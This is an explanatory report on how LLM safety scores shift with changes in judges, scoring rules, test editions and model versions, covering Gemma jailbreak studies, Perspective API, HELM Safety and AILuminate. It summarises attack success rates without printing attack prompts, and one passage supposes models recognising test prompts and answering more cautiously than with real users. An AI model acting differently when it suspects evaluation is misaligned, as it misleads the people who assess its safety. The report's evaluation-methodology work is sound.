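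As with decoding settings, testing the defaults suits people who use each release unmodified. It is less useful to a company that plans to add its own prompt, filter and training data. Touvron and colleagues told developers to test and tune Llama 2 Chat for safety in their own application before deploying it, and later measurements support that advice. A company that builds a customer-service assistant on Llama needs to test the finished assistant, because its refusals may differ from those of the model that Meta released.

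## Changes in test sets, judges and scoring rules

A model's safety score can change even if its checkpoint and settings stay the same, because researchers and companies also revise the test prompts, the judge and the rule that turns verdicts into a score.

### Counting refusals or counting harm

Mitra's study of four Gemma generations has two versions with different scoring rules. A small Llama model judged, yes or no, whether each response was a refusal, whether it contained harmful content, and whether it was relevant to the request. The first version, *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026), counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. The revision counted a response only if it contained harmful content.

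| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, first version (non-refusals) | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Attack success rate, revision (harmful content) | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| First figure divided by second | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The generations rank in the same order under both rules, with Gemma 4 safest and Gemma 3 least safe, but the rates fell by a factor of two to three. Comparing the original 33.9% for Gemma 4 with another family's result from a study that counted only responses with harmful content would make Gemma look almost three times as dangerous as it should.

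Gemma 2's safety lead over Gemma 1 also shrank, from 14 points under the first rule to 2 points under the second. Mitra first reported this lead and the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 as statistically significant, then withdrew both claims in the revision.

The rule mattered most for replayed attacks, which Mitra saved from one generation and tried on another. The first version reported that 44% to 46% of them worked on Gemma 3, but in the revision no pairing of generations exceeds 7.9%. Most of the replies first counted as successes were therefore neither refusals nor harmful. The order also changed on misinformation, where Gemma 1 did slightly worse than Gemma 2 under the first rule (33.3% against 28.7%) and better under the second (7.4% against 16.7%).

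Some scoring rules undercount unsafe responses. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) scored the same responses with a Claude model and with a program that searches for set phrases. The program labelled fewer than 1% of the responses unsafe and missed most of those the Claude model flagged.

### A new rubric that looked like progress

A change in the scoring rule can also look like a change in the models. In *PediatricAnxietyBench*, Zolfaghari (2025) put 300 questions from worried parents to Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. A program searched each response for certain phrases and gave it a safety score out of 15. The average score was 5.50.

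In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, Zolfaghari (2026) ran a second round with the same questions, system prompt and decoding settings, and added Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. The three models averaged between 9.70 and 10.39. Zolfaghari concluded that safety training had made measurable progress across successive model releases.

But the two Llama models were the same in both rounds, and both rounds apparently took place in December 2025. The rubric was different:

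| Feature of the response | Points, first round | Points, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious phrases | 2 each, up to 6 | up to 3 in total |
| Advice to see a doctor | 3 | 5 |
| Emergency advice | 3 | 2 |
| Definite diagnosis | −3 if present | 3 if absent |
| Drug dose | not scored | 2 if absent |

A response that sends the parent to a doctor, offers no diagnosis or dose, and contains none of the listed cautious phrases earns 3 points under the first rubric and 10 under the second. The median score of all three models in the second round was also 10. Applying the second rubric to the average results of the first round gives roughly 9 to 11 points, depending on how often the responses included a dose. The scores are therefore no evidence that the models improved. Zolfaghari noted that the points for cautious phrases weren't comparable between the rounds, but still presented the higher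 totals as progress.

The two Llama models also swapped places. The 70B model led by 1.31 points in the first round and trailed by 0.66 in the second, which Zolfaghari called a "scale paradox". The likely cause is that Zolfaghari scored technical failures as 0. The hosting service had limited the number of requests, so 24 of the 300 questions to the 70B model got no response. Without those zeros, the model's average is 9.70 × 300/276, or about 10.54, higher than either of the smaller models. Zolfaghari describes the zeros as a conservative choice and reports that leaving them out did not change the conclusions, but that is hard to reconcile with these averages. Latif and colleagues did the opposite and counted GPT-5.5's empty replies as safe.

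### How well judges agree

A rule that requires harmful content depends on how accurately the judge identifies it. Mitra had a larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, check 52 of the stored responses. The two judges agreed on whether the response was a refusal in 96.2% of cases. The larger judge confirmed 34 (74%) of the 46 responses that the smaller one had called harmful, but Cohen's kappa for the harm labels was only 0.15.

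Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Mitra's figures are consistent with the larger judge also calling three of the other six responses harmful. In that case, the judges agree on 37 of the 52 responses, or 71%. But the smaller judge called 88% of the responses harmful and the larger one 71%, so random labels at those rates would match about 66% of the time (0.88 × 0.71 + 0.12 × 0.29). Kappa is therefore (0.71 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.15.

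Kappa is low partly because a high value is hard to reach when nearly every response gets the same label. Even so, the audit provides little evidence that the small judge can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones once a model has agreed to respond. Its errors also seem uneven across topics. The small judge labelled every copyright response in the sample harmful, compared with only half for the larger judge.

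If about a quarter of the harmful labels were wrong for every Gemma generation, all the rates would be too high, but their order would stay the same. For Gemma 3 to be safer than Gemma 1, more than a third of Gemma 3's harmful labels would have to be wrong while all of Gemma 1's were right. That seems unlikely, but 52 responses are too few to rule it out.

Agreement on labels varies widely between studies. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports a kappa of 0.86 between human labels and the Claude judge on whether a response gave useful harmful content. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three open-weight judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on 15 benchmarks. All three gave the same label to only about 22% of some 280,000 responses, and pairs of judges agreed on 36% to 53%. Three judges choosing at random between two labels would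 all agree 25% of the time, and less often if there were more labels. The paper used the majority label, which must depend heavily on the choice of judges when they disagree so often.

### How a judge can reverse two families

A judge can rank two model families in the wrong order if it makes different mistakes on each. Suppose Family A often responds to harmful requests by explaining at length why they are dangerous, and the judge mistakes many of those explanations for harmful content. Family B often words its harmful answers indirectly, and the judge misses many of them. Family A could then be rated less safe than Family B even if it gives fewer harmful answers.

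| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 200 | 300 |
| Unsafe responses the judge flags | 180 (90%) | 210 (70%) |
| Safe responses | 800 | 700 |
| Safe responses the judge flags by mistake | 160 (20%) | 35 (5%) |
| True attack success rate | 20% | 30% |
| Measured attack success rate | 34% | 24.5% |

Family A is actually 10 points safer, but the study would report that B is 9.5 points safer. Testing more prompts would only make this wrong result look more certain. The judge correctly classifies 82% of A's responses and 87.5% of B's, so readers couldn't tell from its overall accuracy of about 85% that the ranking was reversed.

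Now suppose the testers replace the judge with one that catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, whichever family wrote them. Family A's measured rate becomes 24% and family B's 31%. The published order reverses, and a reader might conclude that A had improved or B had got worse, even though neither model had changed.

If people label a sample of responses from each family by hand, the testers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

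α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where TPR is the judge's detection rate and FPR its false-positive rate. For family A under the first judge, this is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 20%. The correction needs good estimates. If the hand-labelled sample put A's false-positive rate at 15%, the corrected rate would be 25%, and at 25% it would be 14%.

The numbers in this example are invented, but real judges also make different kinds of mistakes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven automated judges on Chinese-language responses from four models in *Who Judges the Judges?*. They compared the verdicts with reference labels that several language models had produced and safety experts had partly checked. On adversarial prompts, no judge had both the best detection rate and the fewest false alarms. All seven missed more unsafe responses when the prompt used an acrostic, a text in which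 the first characters of the lines spell out a message. Any of the seven would therefore make a model that is unusually willing to write harmful acrostics look safer than it is.

Yang and his co-authors also cite the earlier paper *Know Thy Judge*, which found that a response's style can affect how often judges miss harmful content. This could affect comparisons between model families, because developers train them to write in different styles.

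### The Perspective API

The best-documented case of a changing judge is the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and researchers often count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, resubmitted old texts to a toxicity-scoring service to see whether their scores had changed. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings that testers ask models to continue. According to the scores published in 2020, 21,744 of the openings were toxic. In February 2023, the same service rated only 11,676 of them toxic.

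Updates to the scoring service changed the test set as well as the judge, because testers report results separately for prompts the service labels toxic and non-toxic. Many studies scored their models' new text with the current service but kept the 2020 labels for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this mixture made models look less toxic than they would have if the testers had scored everything at the same time.

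The team also rescored the saved responses of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. The share of toxic responses changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%. Recently added models kept their scores, so the original ranking had combined scores from different versions of the judge. The top models barely moved. Most came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and her co-authors worked.

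Copied scores can also make a new method look better than it is. Researchers proposing a way to reduce toxicity often copy the older methods' results from earlier papers. If the scoring service now gives lower toxicity scores than it did then, only the new method benefits. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text from one recent method, UDDIA, within months of its publication, its worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

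The newer scores may well be more accurate. Jigsaw retrained its scoring model partly to correct biases, and an early version had rated the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. But Jigsaw didn't let users choose a fixed version, and it warned that it couldn't announce every update, so researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in scores between two dates came from the language models or from Jigsaw's scoring service.

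In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They describe two further problems that could affect a comparison of families. The service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a family that begins with a long, polite introduction would have an advantage. Some developers also used the service to remove toxic text from their training data. Their models would tend to avoid whatever it flags, including text it flags by mistake, and so do well when evaluated with it.

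According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, and the company won't help users move to a replacement. Researchers won't be able to repeat these measurements after that. Hartmann and colleagues have released the service's scores for 5.9 million texts, which researchers can use to compare a new judge with the old one, but not to score a new model's responses. To add a 2027 model to an old toxicity ranking, researchers will have to rescore every model in it with another judge, which is possible only if someone saved the old models' responses.

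### When a judge model retires

Developers are also retiring language models that serve as judges. For XSTest, a test of harmless and dangerous questions, Röttger and colleagues used labels from two people and a GPT-4 judge. OpenAI lists shutdown dates between March and October 2026 for the 2023 GPT-4 snapshots. The human labels remain usable, but testers can't apply the same GPT-4 judge to newer models. OpenAI also shut off its text-moderation classifier in October 2025 and directed users to its successor, omni-moderation, so studies that relied on the old classifier face the same problem.

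Other studies depend on hosted judges that are still available or were until recently. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku, Latif and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, and Nakao and Takemoto used GPT-5.4. *REACT* (2026) applied the scoring instructions of two public benchmarks, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o as judges. It recorded which snapshot the service used, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. But it kept only the scores and hashes of the prompts and responses, not the text, so nobody can rescore the same responses with a new judge once the original is gone. Mitra's judge, by contrast, is an open-weight Llama model that others can download and run again.

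Replacing a judge with its successor can change the scores in several ways, as Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, showed with 348 machine-learning research proposals. They had older and newer versions of three open-weight judges score the same proposals, and described a judge v as a function

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

In this formula, z(x) is the judge's assessment of proposal x on several criteria, w is the weight given to each criterion, b is the judge's general severity, and g is how the judge converts the result into a score. A new version of the judge can change each of these separately, and each change needs a different remedy.

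If only b changes, every score moves in the same direction and the order stays the same. Qwen 3.6 came closest to this case, scoring about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5. Testers can convert old scores to the new scale by having both judges score a common sample. A safety judge that changed in this way would raise or lower every family's attack success rate, much as Mitra's new rule did.

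If w changes, some proposals change rank, and converting the old scores cannot recover the new order, so the testers have to score everything again. Even with Qwen, 37% of the proposals in the judges' top 30% were replaced, though some of that turnover would also occur between two runs of the same judge.

If g becomes nearly flat, the judge stops distinguishing between proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, though its predecessor had not. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so someone who read only the comments might have missed the fault. Rewording the instructions partly fixed it, and the judge worked normally on computer code. Zhang and Yang recommend withholding such a judge, and suggest that about 200 test calls can reveal which of the three problems a new version has.

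They also tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Qwen became more lenient. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on proposals chosen for the test, but the difference on the wider set was small enough to be chance. Testers therefore can't correct an old safety score by assuming that the new judge is harsher. Three pairs of judges are too few to show what usually happens, and scores for research proposals may behave differently from yes-or-no safety verdicts.

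Newer or larger judges aren't reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on general judging tasks. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a clear gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. Asking the same judge repeatedly also helped little, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. On one task, a majority vote over five answers from the smallest Qwen3 raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

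Keeping an open-weight judge unchanged avoids these problems but may create another. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that judges trained on stronger models' responses were less accurate on weaker models' responses, though still about as good there as judges trained on the weaker models' responses. If safety judges behave similarly, a fixed judge's error rates could differ between an old generation and a new one, and part of the measured change in safety would come from the judge.

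### Scores near the ceiling

A test also loses its value for ranking families when most models get nearly every prompt right. HELM Safety, Stanford's safety leaderboard, averages five tests, each with a maximum of 1. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that assesses AI companies' safety practices, listed these results from November 3, 2025:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ (social bias) | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Average |
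|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, while scores on every other test vary by at most 0.08. The ranking therefore depends mostly on HarmBench, which accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without it, the six averages are within 0.04 of each other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 tie at about 0.98.

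Most of the differences on XSTest are too small to separate the models reliably. The test, by Röttger and colleagues, has 450 prompts, so scores of 0.96 and 0.97 differ by only four or five prompts. That gap is well within the 95% margin for such a difference, which is about 2.4 points if the two sets of errors are unrelated. In 2023, the same prompts separated Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4 by tens of points. A Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, which covers the HELM results of 81 models, now lists XSTest as saturated.

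An old ranking based on a saturated test is hard to update. If newer models from two families both score 0.97, the lower-ranked family may have caught up, or the test may now be too easy to show the remaining difference. The second explanation is a real possibility, because Grok 4 scored at least 0.92 on four of the tests but only 0.40 on the fifth.

### Prompts that models may have seen before

High scores can also come from contamination, where test prompts or their answers end up in a model's training data. Most safety benchmarks are public, and developers train on large amounts of internet text. They may also deliberately use published prompts in safety training. That can make a model safer on those exact requests, but its score is then a weaker guide to how it handles requests it hasn't seen.

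Suppose a model handles 70% of unfamiliar prompts safely, and that it has learned the right response to 40% of a benchmark's prompts. Its expected score is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82,

which is 12 points too high as an estimate for new prompts. A second model that responds safely to 75% of unfamiliar prompts, and has seen none of the benchmark, would score 0.75 and rank below it.

Contamination tends to favour newer models, because test prompts have had more time to spread before those models are trained. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, before Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, so it can't have learned from the finished test, but a Llama model trained in 2025 could have. If the newer model scores better, part of the improvement could come from familiarity with the prompts, and the scores alone can't show how much.

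A model might also recognise that a prompt looks like a test, even if it has never seen that prompt before, and respond more cautiously than it would to an ordinary user. Benchmark questions are often short, blunt and free of context, unlike most real conversations. If recognition lowers every family's attack success rate equally, the safety ranking doesn't change, but a family that is better at spotting tests would rank as safer than it should.

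Judges can also be familiar with the test material. Zhang and Yang checked whether their judges could identify the titles of the proposals they were scoring, since the proposals came from conference papers that a newer judge might have been trained on. They caution that recognising a paper doesn't prove it was in the training data.

Testers can look for contamination by writing new prompts of the same kind and difficulty. If one family's score drops much more than another's on the new prompts, its old score probably depended partly on familiarity with the old ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues could do this for their Chinese benchmark. They published all 37,660 prompts and responses, which future models may train on, but not the templates that turn plain requests into adversarial ones.

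## How to build comparisons that can be repeated

Researchers can't stop developers from replacing models or companies from closing the services used to judge those models. But they can plan a safety comparison so that, when a score changes, someone can work out whether the model, the prompts or the judge caused the change. Keeping good records is the way to do this that takes the fewest resources. Running old and new models side by side takes more but lets researchers answer more questions.

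### What to keep from each run

A name such as Mistral 7B could refer to several checkpoints, so a study of open-weight models should record the exact checkpoint and a hash of every file that came with it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. Comparing hashes would reveal a new chat template or new default decoding settings even if the weights were the same. Testers can't calculate a hash for a hosted model, but they can record the snapshot, the company that served it, the time of each request and any model name the service returned.

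The raw responses matter most, because nobody can generate them again once a hosted model is gone. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, introduced the Stanford leaderboard of that name, which began with 24 models and five public benchmarks. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), all HELM leaderboards make every request and response public. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

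The record of a run takes up little space. For OpenAI's snapshot o1-2024-12-17 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts, Stanford CRFM keeps eight files totaling about 2 megabytes. They include the requests, the model's responses, the statistics for each prompt and a run specification. *HELM Benchmark*, from systems-analysis.ru, explains that a run specification combines the test, model, prompt format, scoring and other settings.

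With these files, another researcher can apply a new judge, correct a scoring mistake or calculate a paired margin of error for two models. They can also decide how to count empty replies, such as the 115 that Latif and colleagues received from GPT-5.5 and treated as safe.

The record should also show which responses the judge failed to grade. Kaiyom and colleagues tried four judges on the HarmBench responses of DBRX Instruct, a model that did very badly on that test. GPT-4o gave a usable verdict every time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave one for only 72.8% of the responses because it often refused to grade harmful text. If testers dropped the ungraded responses, they could exclude many of a dangerous model's worst answers and make it look safer than it is. HELM Safety averaged the scores of two judges that rarely failed, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

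Publishing everything has drawbacks, because some responses contain usable harmful instructions and developers can train on the prompts. A team could instead publish the scores and give the text only to researchers who apply for it. *REACT* deleted the text and kept only hashes, which makes rescoring impossible.

### Numbered releases and outdated results

Numbered releases let a team tie a correction to the results it affects. Stanford CRFM hosts several numbered releases of HELM Safety, from version 0.1.0 in August 2024 to version 1.7.0 in May 2025, and systems-analysis.ru lists a version 1.17.0 from November 2025. In June 2026, Stanford CRFM posted a notice that a bug had affected version 1.0.0 of its Arabic leaderboard, so anyone who had cited that version knew to check. Innodata gave readers no such guidance when it issued corrections in February 2025.

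The release number alone doesn't identify the whole procedure. HELM's software has its own version numbers, and installing a particular version won't necessarily reproduce an old leaderboard, as systems-analysis.ru points out. Version 1.7.0 of HELM Safety includes a file that, judging by its name, Stanford CRFM uses to match runs to the batches they came from. A single release may therefore combine runs from different dates, so a careful citation also gives the run date.

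Kaiyom and colleagues also marked which earlier results were out of date. Their coverage table has a row for each of the 24 models and a column for each of the five benchmarks. A full circle means that the model's developer or the benchmark's creators had already reported a result for that version of the model. A half-filled circle means that only a previous version had been evaluated, and an empty circle means that there was no earlier evaluation. HELM Safety then tested every model on every benchmark.

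These marks are most useful when two versions share a name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first in HELM Safety 1.0. In their article of November 8, 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues stressed that this result was for the version of June 20, not the one Anthropic had released on October 22. A month later, MLCommons launched its AILuminate benchmark with a grade for the October version. Someone who combined the two results as evidence about "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" would have mixed two models.

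Two well-documented HarmBench results show that good records don't make a ranking hold under other conditions. On the plain prompts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.73, with higher scores safer. When Kaiyom and colleagues added text generated by an automated attack to get round refusals, GPT-4 Turbo fell to 0.60 and Llama 3 8B to 0.63, which reversed their order.

A coverage table also needs someone to keep it current. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers will maintain the code as best they can, and the existing leaderboards will stay online, but Stanford won't add new evaluations to them. HELM Safety is therefore becoming a record of older models, useful as a starting point for new comparisons but not as a guide to current ones.

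### AILuminate's hidden prompts and relative grades

HELM Safety's prompts are public, which makes the test easy to repeat but also makes the prompts easy to train on. MLCommons instead keeps the official AILuminate prompts secret. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. Three suppliers provided new prompts in 12 categories of harm, and MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool. One is a practice set that developers can use to look for problems. A tenth of it is public, and MLCommons supplies the rest on request. The other is the official set, which MLCommons uses for grading. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can swap into the official set to check whether models have become too familiar with the old ones.

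Two matched sets make it possible to detect training on the practice prompts. If a model's true rate of violating responses is 3% on both sets, chance alone would make the two measured rates differ by more than about 0.43 points only one time in 20. If a model does a full point better on the practice set, its developer has probably tuned it to those prompts. The real margin is somewhat wider, because suppliers could write some prompts as variants of others.

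An ensemble of language models judges the responses. Some are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further for this task, and others are general models with special instructions. Using several reduces the risk that a judge will favour models from its own developer. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could copy the ensemble, use it as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system.

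Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't reproduce a grade. They can run the practice prompts with their own judge, but they have to trust MLCommons for the official result. Ghosh and colleagues also expect to keep improving the ensemble, so a grade may depend on when MLCommons issued it.

Most grades depend on a ratio:

S* = S(model) / S(reference)

S is the percentage of responses that the ensemble counts as violations. The reference combines the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion weights and uses the higher of their violation rates. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold, at 0.1% violations.

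A model's grade can therefore change even if the model doesn't. If a model's violation rate is 3% and the reference's is 2.5%, the ratio is 1.2 and the model is graded Good. If better small models later bring the reference's rate down to 1.5%, the ratio becomes 2, above the limit of 1.5 for Good, and the same model is graded Fair. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and the standard to rise with it. A rising standard suits a buyer comparing a model with today's alternatives, but a researcher following a family over several years needs the two violation rates behind each grade.

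The judges' mistakes also affect the ratio. MLCommons designed the ensemble to miss few unsafe responses, so it raises many false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this affects grades much less because the reference's score has the same bias, but the bias doesn't cancel completely. Suppose the true violation rates are 2% for a model and 1% for the reference, and the ensemble catches every violation but wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. The measured rates are then about 4% and 3%, so the ratio is 1.33 instead of 2, and the model gets Good instead of Fair. False alarms like these move all the ratios towards 1 and make families look more alike than they are.

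MLCommons has changed AILuminate several times:

| Date | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 0.5 | 13 categories of harm, seven of them with tests |
| December 2024 | 1.0 | 12 categories, all with tests, in English |
| February 2025 | 1.1 | French added |
| By May 2026 | Safety and Jailbreak benchmarks | Chinese safety tests and tests of jailbreaks, some with images |

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) gives the details of the trial version, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) gives the date of the French release. When version 1.0 launched, Peter Mattson of MLCommons described it as the start of a process in which the team expected to find and fix problems, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that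 the benchmark family had grown to 59,624 text prompts and 109 tested models by May 2026.

Anyone who publishes an AILuminate result must give the version number and state that results from deprecated versions are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment ...". A system advertised with a result must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested, so a company that adds a new system prompt must present its system as untested.

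MLCommons' own labels are harder to follow. Its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* labels the whole benchmark version 1.1, but in June 2026 MLCommons was calling it Safety v1.0. The page with the French results is also labelled 1.0, and MLCommons describes the test there as being in English. Readers would struggle to tell from these labels whether a version 1.0 result is obsolete. MLCommons also names models inconsistently, giving a date for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version for Mistral Large in the English results, but listing GPT-4o with neither.

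The jailbreak results can't support a comparison of model families because MLCommons removed the models' names from its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, as is its policy for benchmarks still in development. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety fell in every model tested under these attacks, but without names, nobody can check whether it fell more for Llama than for Mistral.

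### Running old models on new tests

Many families have an old score from one version of a test and a new score from another. Running the old model on the new test shows how much of the difference comes from each change. Suppose a family's older model had an attack success rate of 12% in 2024, and its newer model has one of 18% in 2026, on revised prompts with a new judge. The family seems to have become less safe by 6 points. Researchers then run the older model on the 2026 test and get 21%. The full change splits into two parts:

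18 − 12 = (18 − 21) + (21 − 12) = −3 + 9

On the 2026 test, the newer model is 3 points safer than the older one. The other 9 points come from the test becoming harsher.

A comparison of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, for example, needs at least one old checkpoint from each family to correct the scores, because a new judge may score one family's style more harshly than another's. The testers should also repeat part of the old test with the old judge. If the result differs from the published one by more than chance would explain, some detail of the original set-up probably wasn't recorded.

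Researchers could still extend Innodata's comparison by running the six open-weight models from 2024 and the newer Llama 3 8B, Mistral Nemo and Gemma 2 9B on the same corrected datasets. That would show how each family had changed on those datasets.

Researchers can test both versions of a hosted model only while the provider offers both. When the provider announces that it will retire a version, they could run that version one last time. That run should include more prompts than the current test needs, since future tests may reuse some of them. If the judge changes later, the new judge can score the saved responses, but researchers can't collect the retired version's responses to new prompts.

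### Putting two editions on one scale

If the old model is gone, shared prompts can take its place. Suppose the 2026 edition of a test keeps some prompts from the 2024 edition and replaces the others. The Rasch model, a standard tool for comparing school exams, uses the shared prompts to put both editions on one scale. Its formula is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − z))),

where θ is the model's safety and z is the prompt's difficulty. If θ equals z, the model has a 50% chance of responding safely. If θ is one unit higher than z, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%.

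The probabilities depend only on the difference between θ and z, so adding 5 to every θ and every z would leave them unchanged. Each edition's scale therefore has an arbitrary zero, which testers often set at the average difficulty of its prompts. As a result, a θ of 1 in 2024 and a θ of 1 in 2026 can mean different levels of safety.

In this invented example, three prompts appear in both editions, and the testers estimate their difficulty separately each time.

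| Shared prompt | Difficulty on 2024 scale | Difficulty on 2026 scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

The shared prompts look easier in 2026 because the new prompts around them are harder. Their values are 0.9 lower on average than in 2024, so adding 0.9 to any 2026 value converts it to the 2024 scale.

Suppose an old model has a θ of 1.4 on the 2024 scale and its successor has a θ of 0.8 on the 2026 scale. The successor is safer, because its θ on the 2024 scale is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. It would respond safely to an average 2024 prompt 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the old model. The family would wrongly appear to have become less safe if each model were judged on an average prompt from its own edition, because the successor responds safely to an average 2026 prompt only 69% of the time.

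This method is useful for retired snapshots because nobody has to run the old model again. It requires the old results for each prompt, and the same judge has to score both editions. If the old judge is also unavailable, a new one can score the saved responses.

Three shared prompts are too few for a reliable test. If the differences between the two scales have a standard deviation of s across m shared prompts, the standard error of their average is s/√m. With s = 0.3, three prompts give a standard error of 0.17 and 50 prompts give 0.04. Errors also build up as testers link one edition to the next, so after four equally precise and independent links, the standard error is twice as large as after one.

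### When the shared prompts get easier

The calculation assumes that a shared prompt is as difficult in 2026 as it was in 2024. Training on the prompts breaks this assumption. Suppose the developers of the newer models trained them on prompt C, and its difficulty on the 2026 scale falls from −0.3 to −2.1. The difference for C rises from 1.0 to 2.8, which raises the average across the three prompts from 0.9 to 1.5. The new model's converted θ becomes 2.3 instead of 1.7, and its expected rate of safe responses to an average 2024 prompt rises from 85% to 91%. The converted θ of every other model in the 2026 edition is also inflated by 0.6, even if that model never saw prompt C.

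Testers could catch this case because C changed far more than A and B, and they could drop C and use the other two. But if the developers had trained on all three prompts, the differences might have grown by similar amounts, and nothing in the table would look wrong. Shared prompts are therefore safest if they stay secret, as AILuminate's official prompts do.

The Rasch model also assumes that one number, θ, is enough to describe a language model's safety. A higher θ raises the chance of a safe response to every prompt, so the Rasch model can't represent an update that makes a language model safer on one subject and less safe on another. If a family changes in opposite directions on two subjects, as Gemma did on cybercrime and misinformation between generations 2 and 4 in Mitra's study, testers need a separate scale for each.

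Researchers at Stanford fitted the Rasch model to 80% of HELM's 36,450 results on XSTest, the test by Röttger and colleagues, and used it to predict the rest. Given one correct and one incorrect response from the held-out results, it predicted a higher chance of success for the correct one about 90% of the time. That is a good fit, but it doesn't show that the prompts' difficulty stayed the same from year to year. XSTest also mixes harmless and dangerous questions, so the θ estimated from it reflects both willingness to help and willingness to refuse.

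Saturated tests are of little use for linking. If every model responds safely to a prompt, the formula can't give the prompt a definite difficulty, because any sufficiently low value fits. Testers need shared prompts that some models still fail.

### Are old versions and fixed tests worth the trouble?

A critic could object that tests of fixed versions describe models that few people still use. Benchmarks do drop models quickly. According to Google's changelog, Android Bench, a coding benchmark, archived Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on July 8, 2026, the same day it added Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. A buyer who wants to know about the newest Claude has little use for a score for Opus 4.6, even if the score is repeatable.

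The objection is right about buyers, but without a fixed version for comparison, nobody can measure how much the newest model has changed. Old versions can also stay in use for years. In May 2026, OpenAI still served the June 2023 snapshot to anyone who requested gpt-4. A good compromise is to test a fixed version and the current default on the same day. Results from the fixed version can be compared with earlier studies, while results from the default show what new users are getting.

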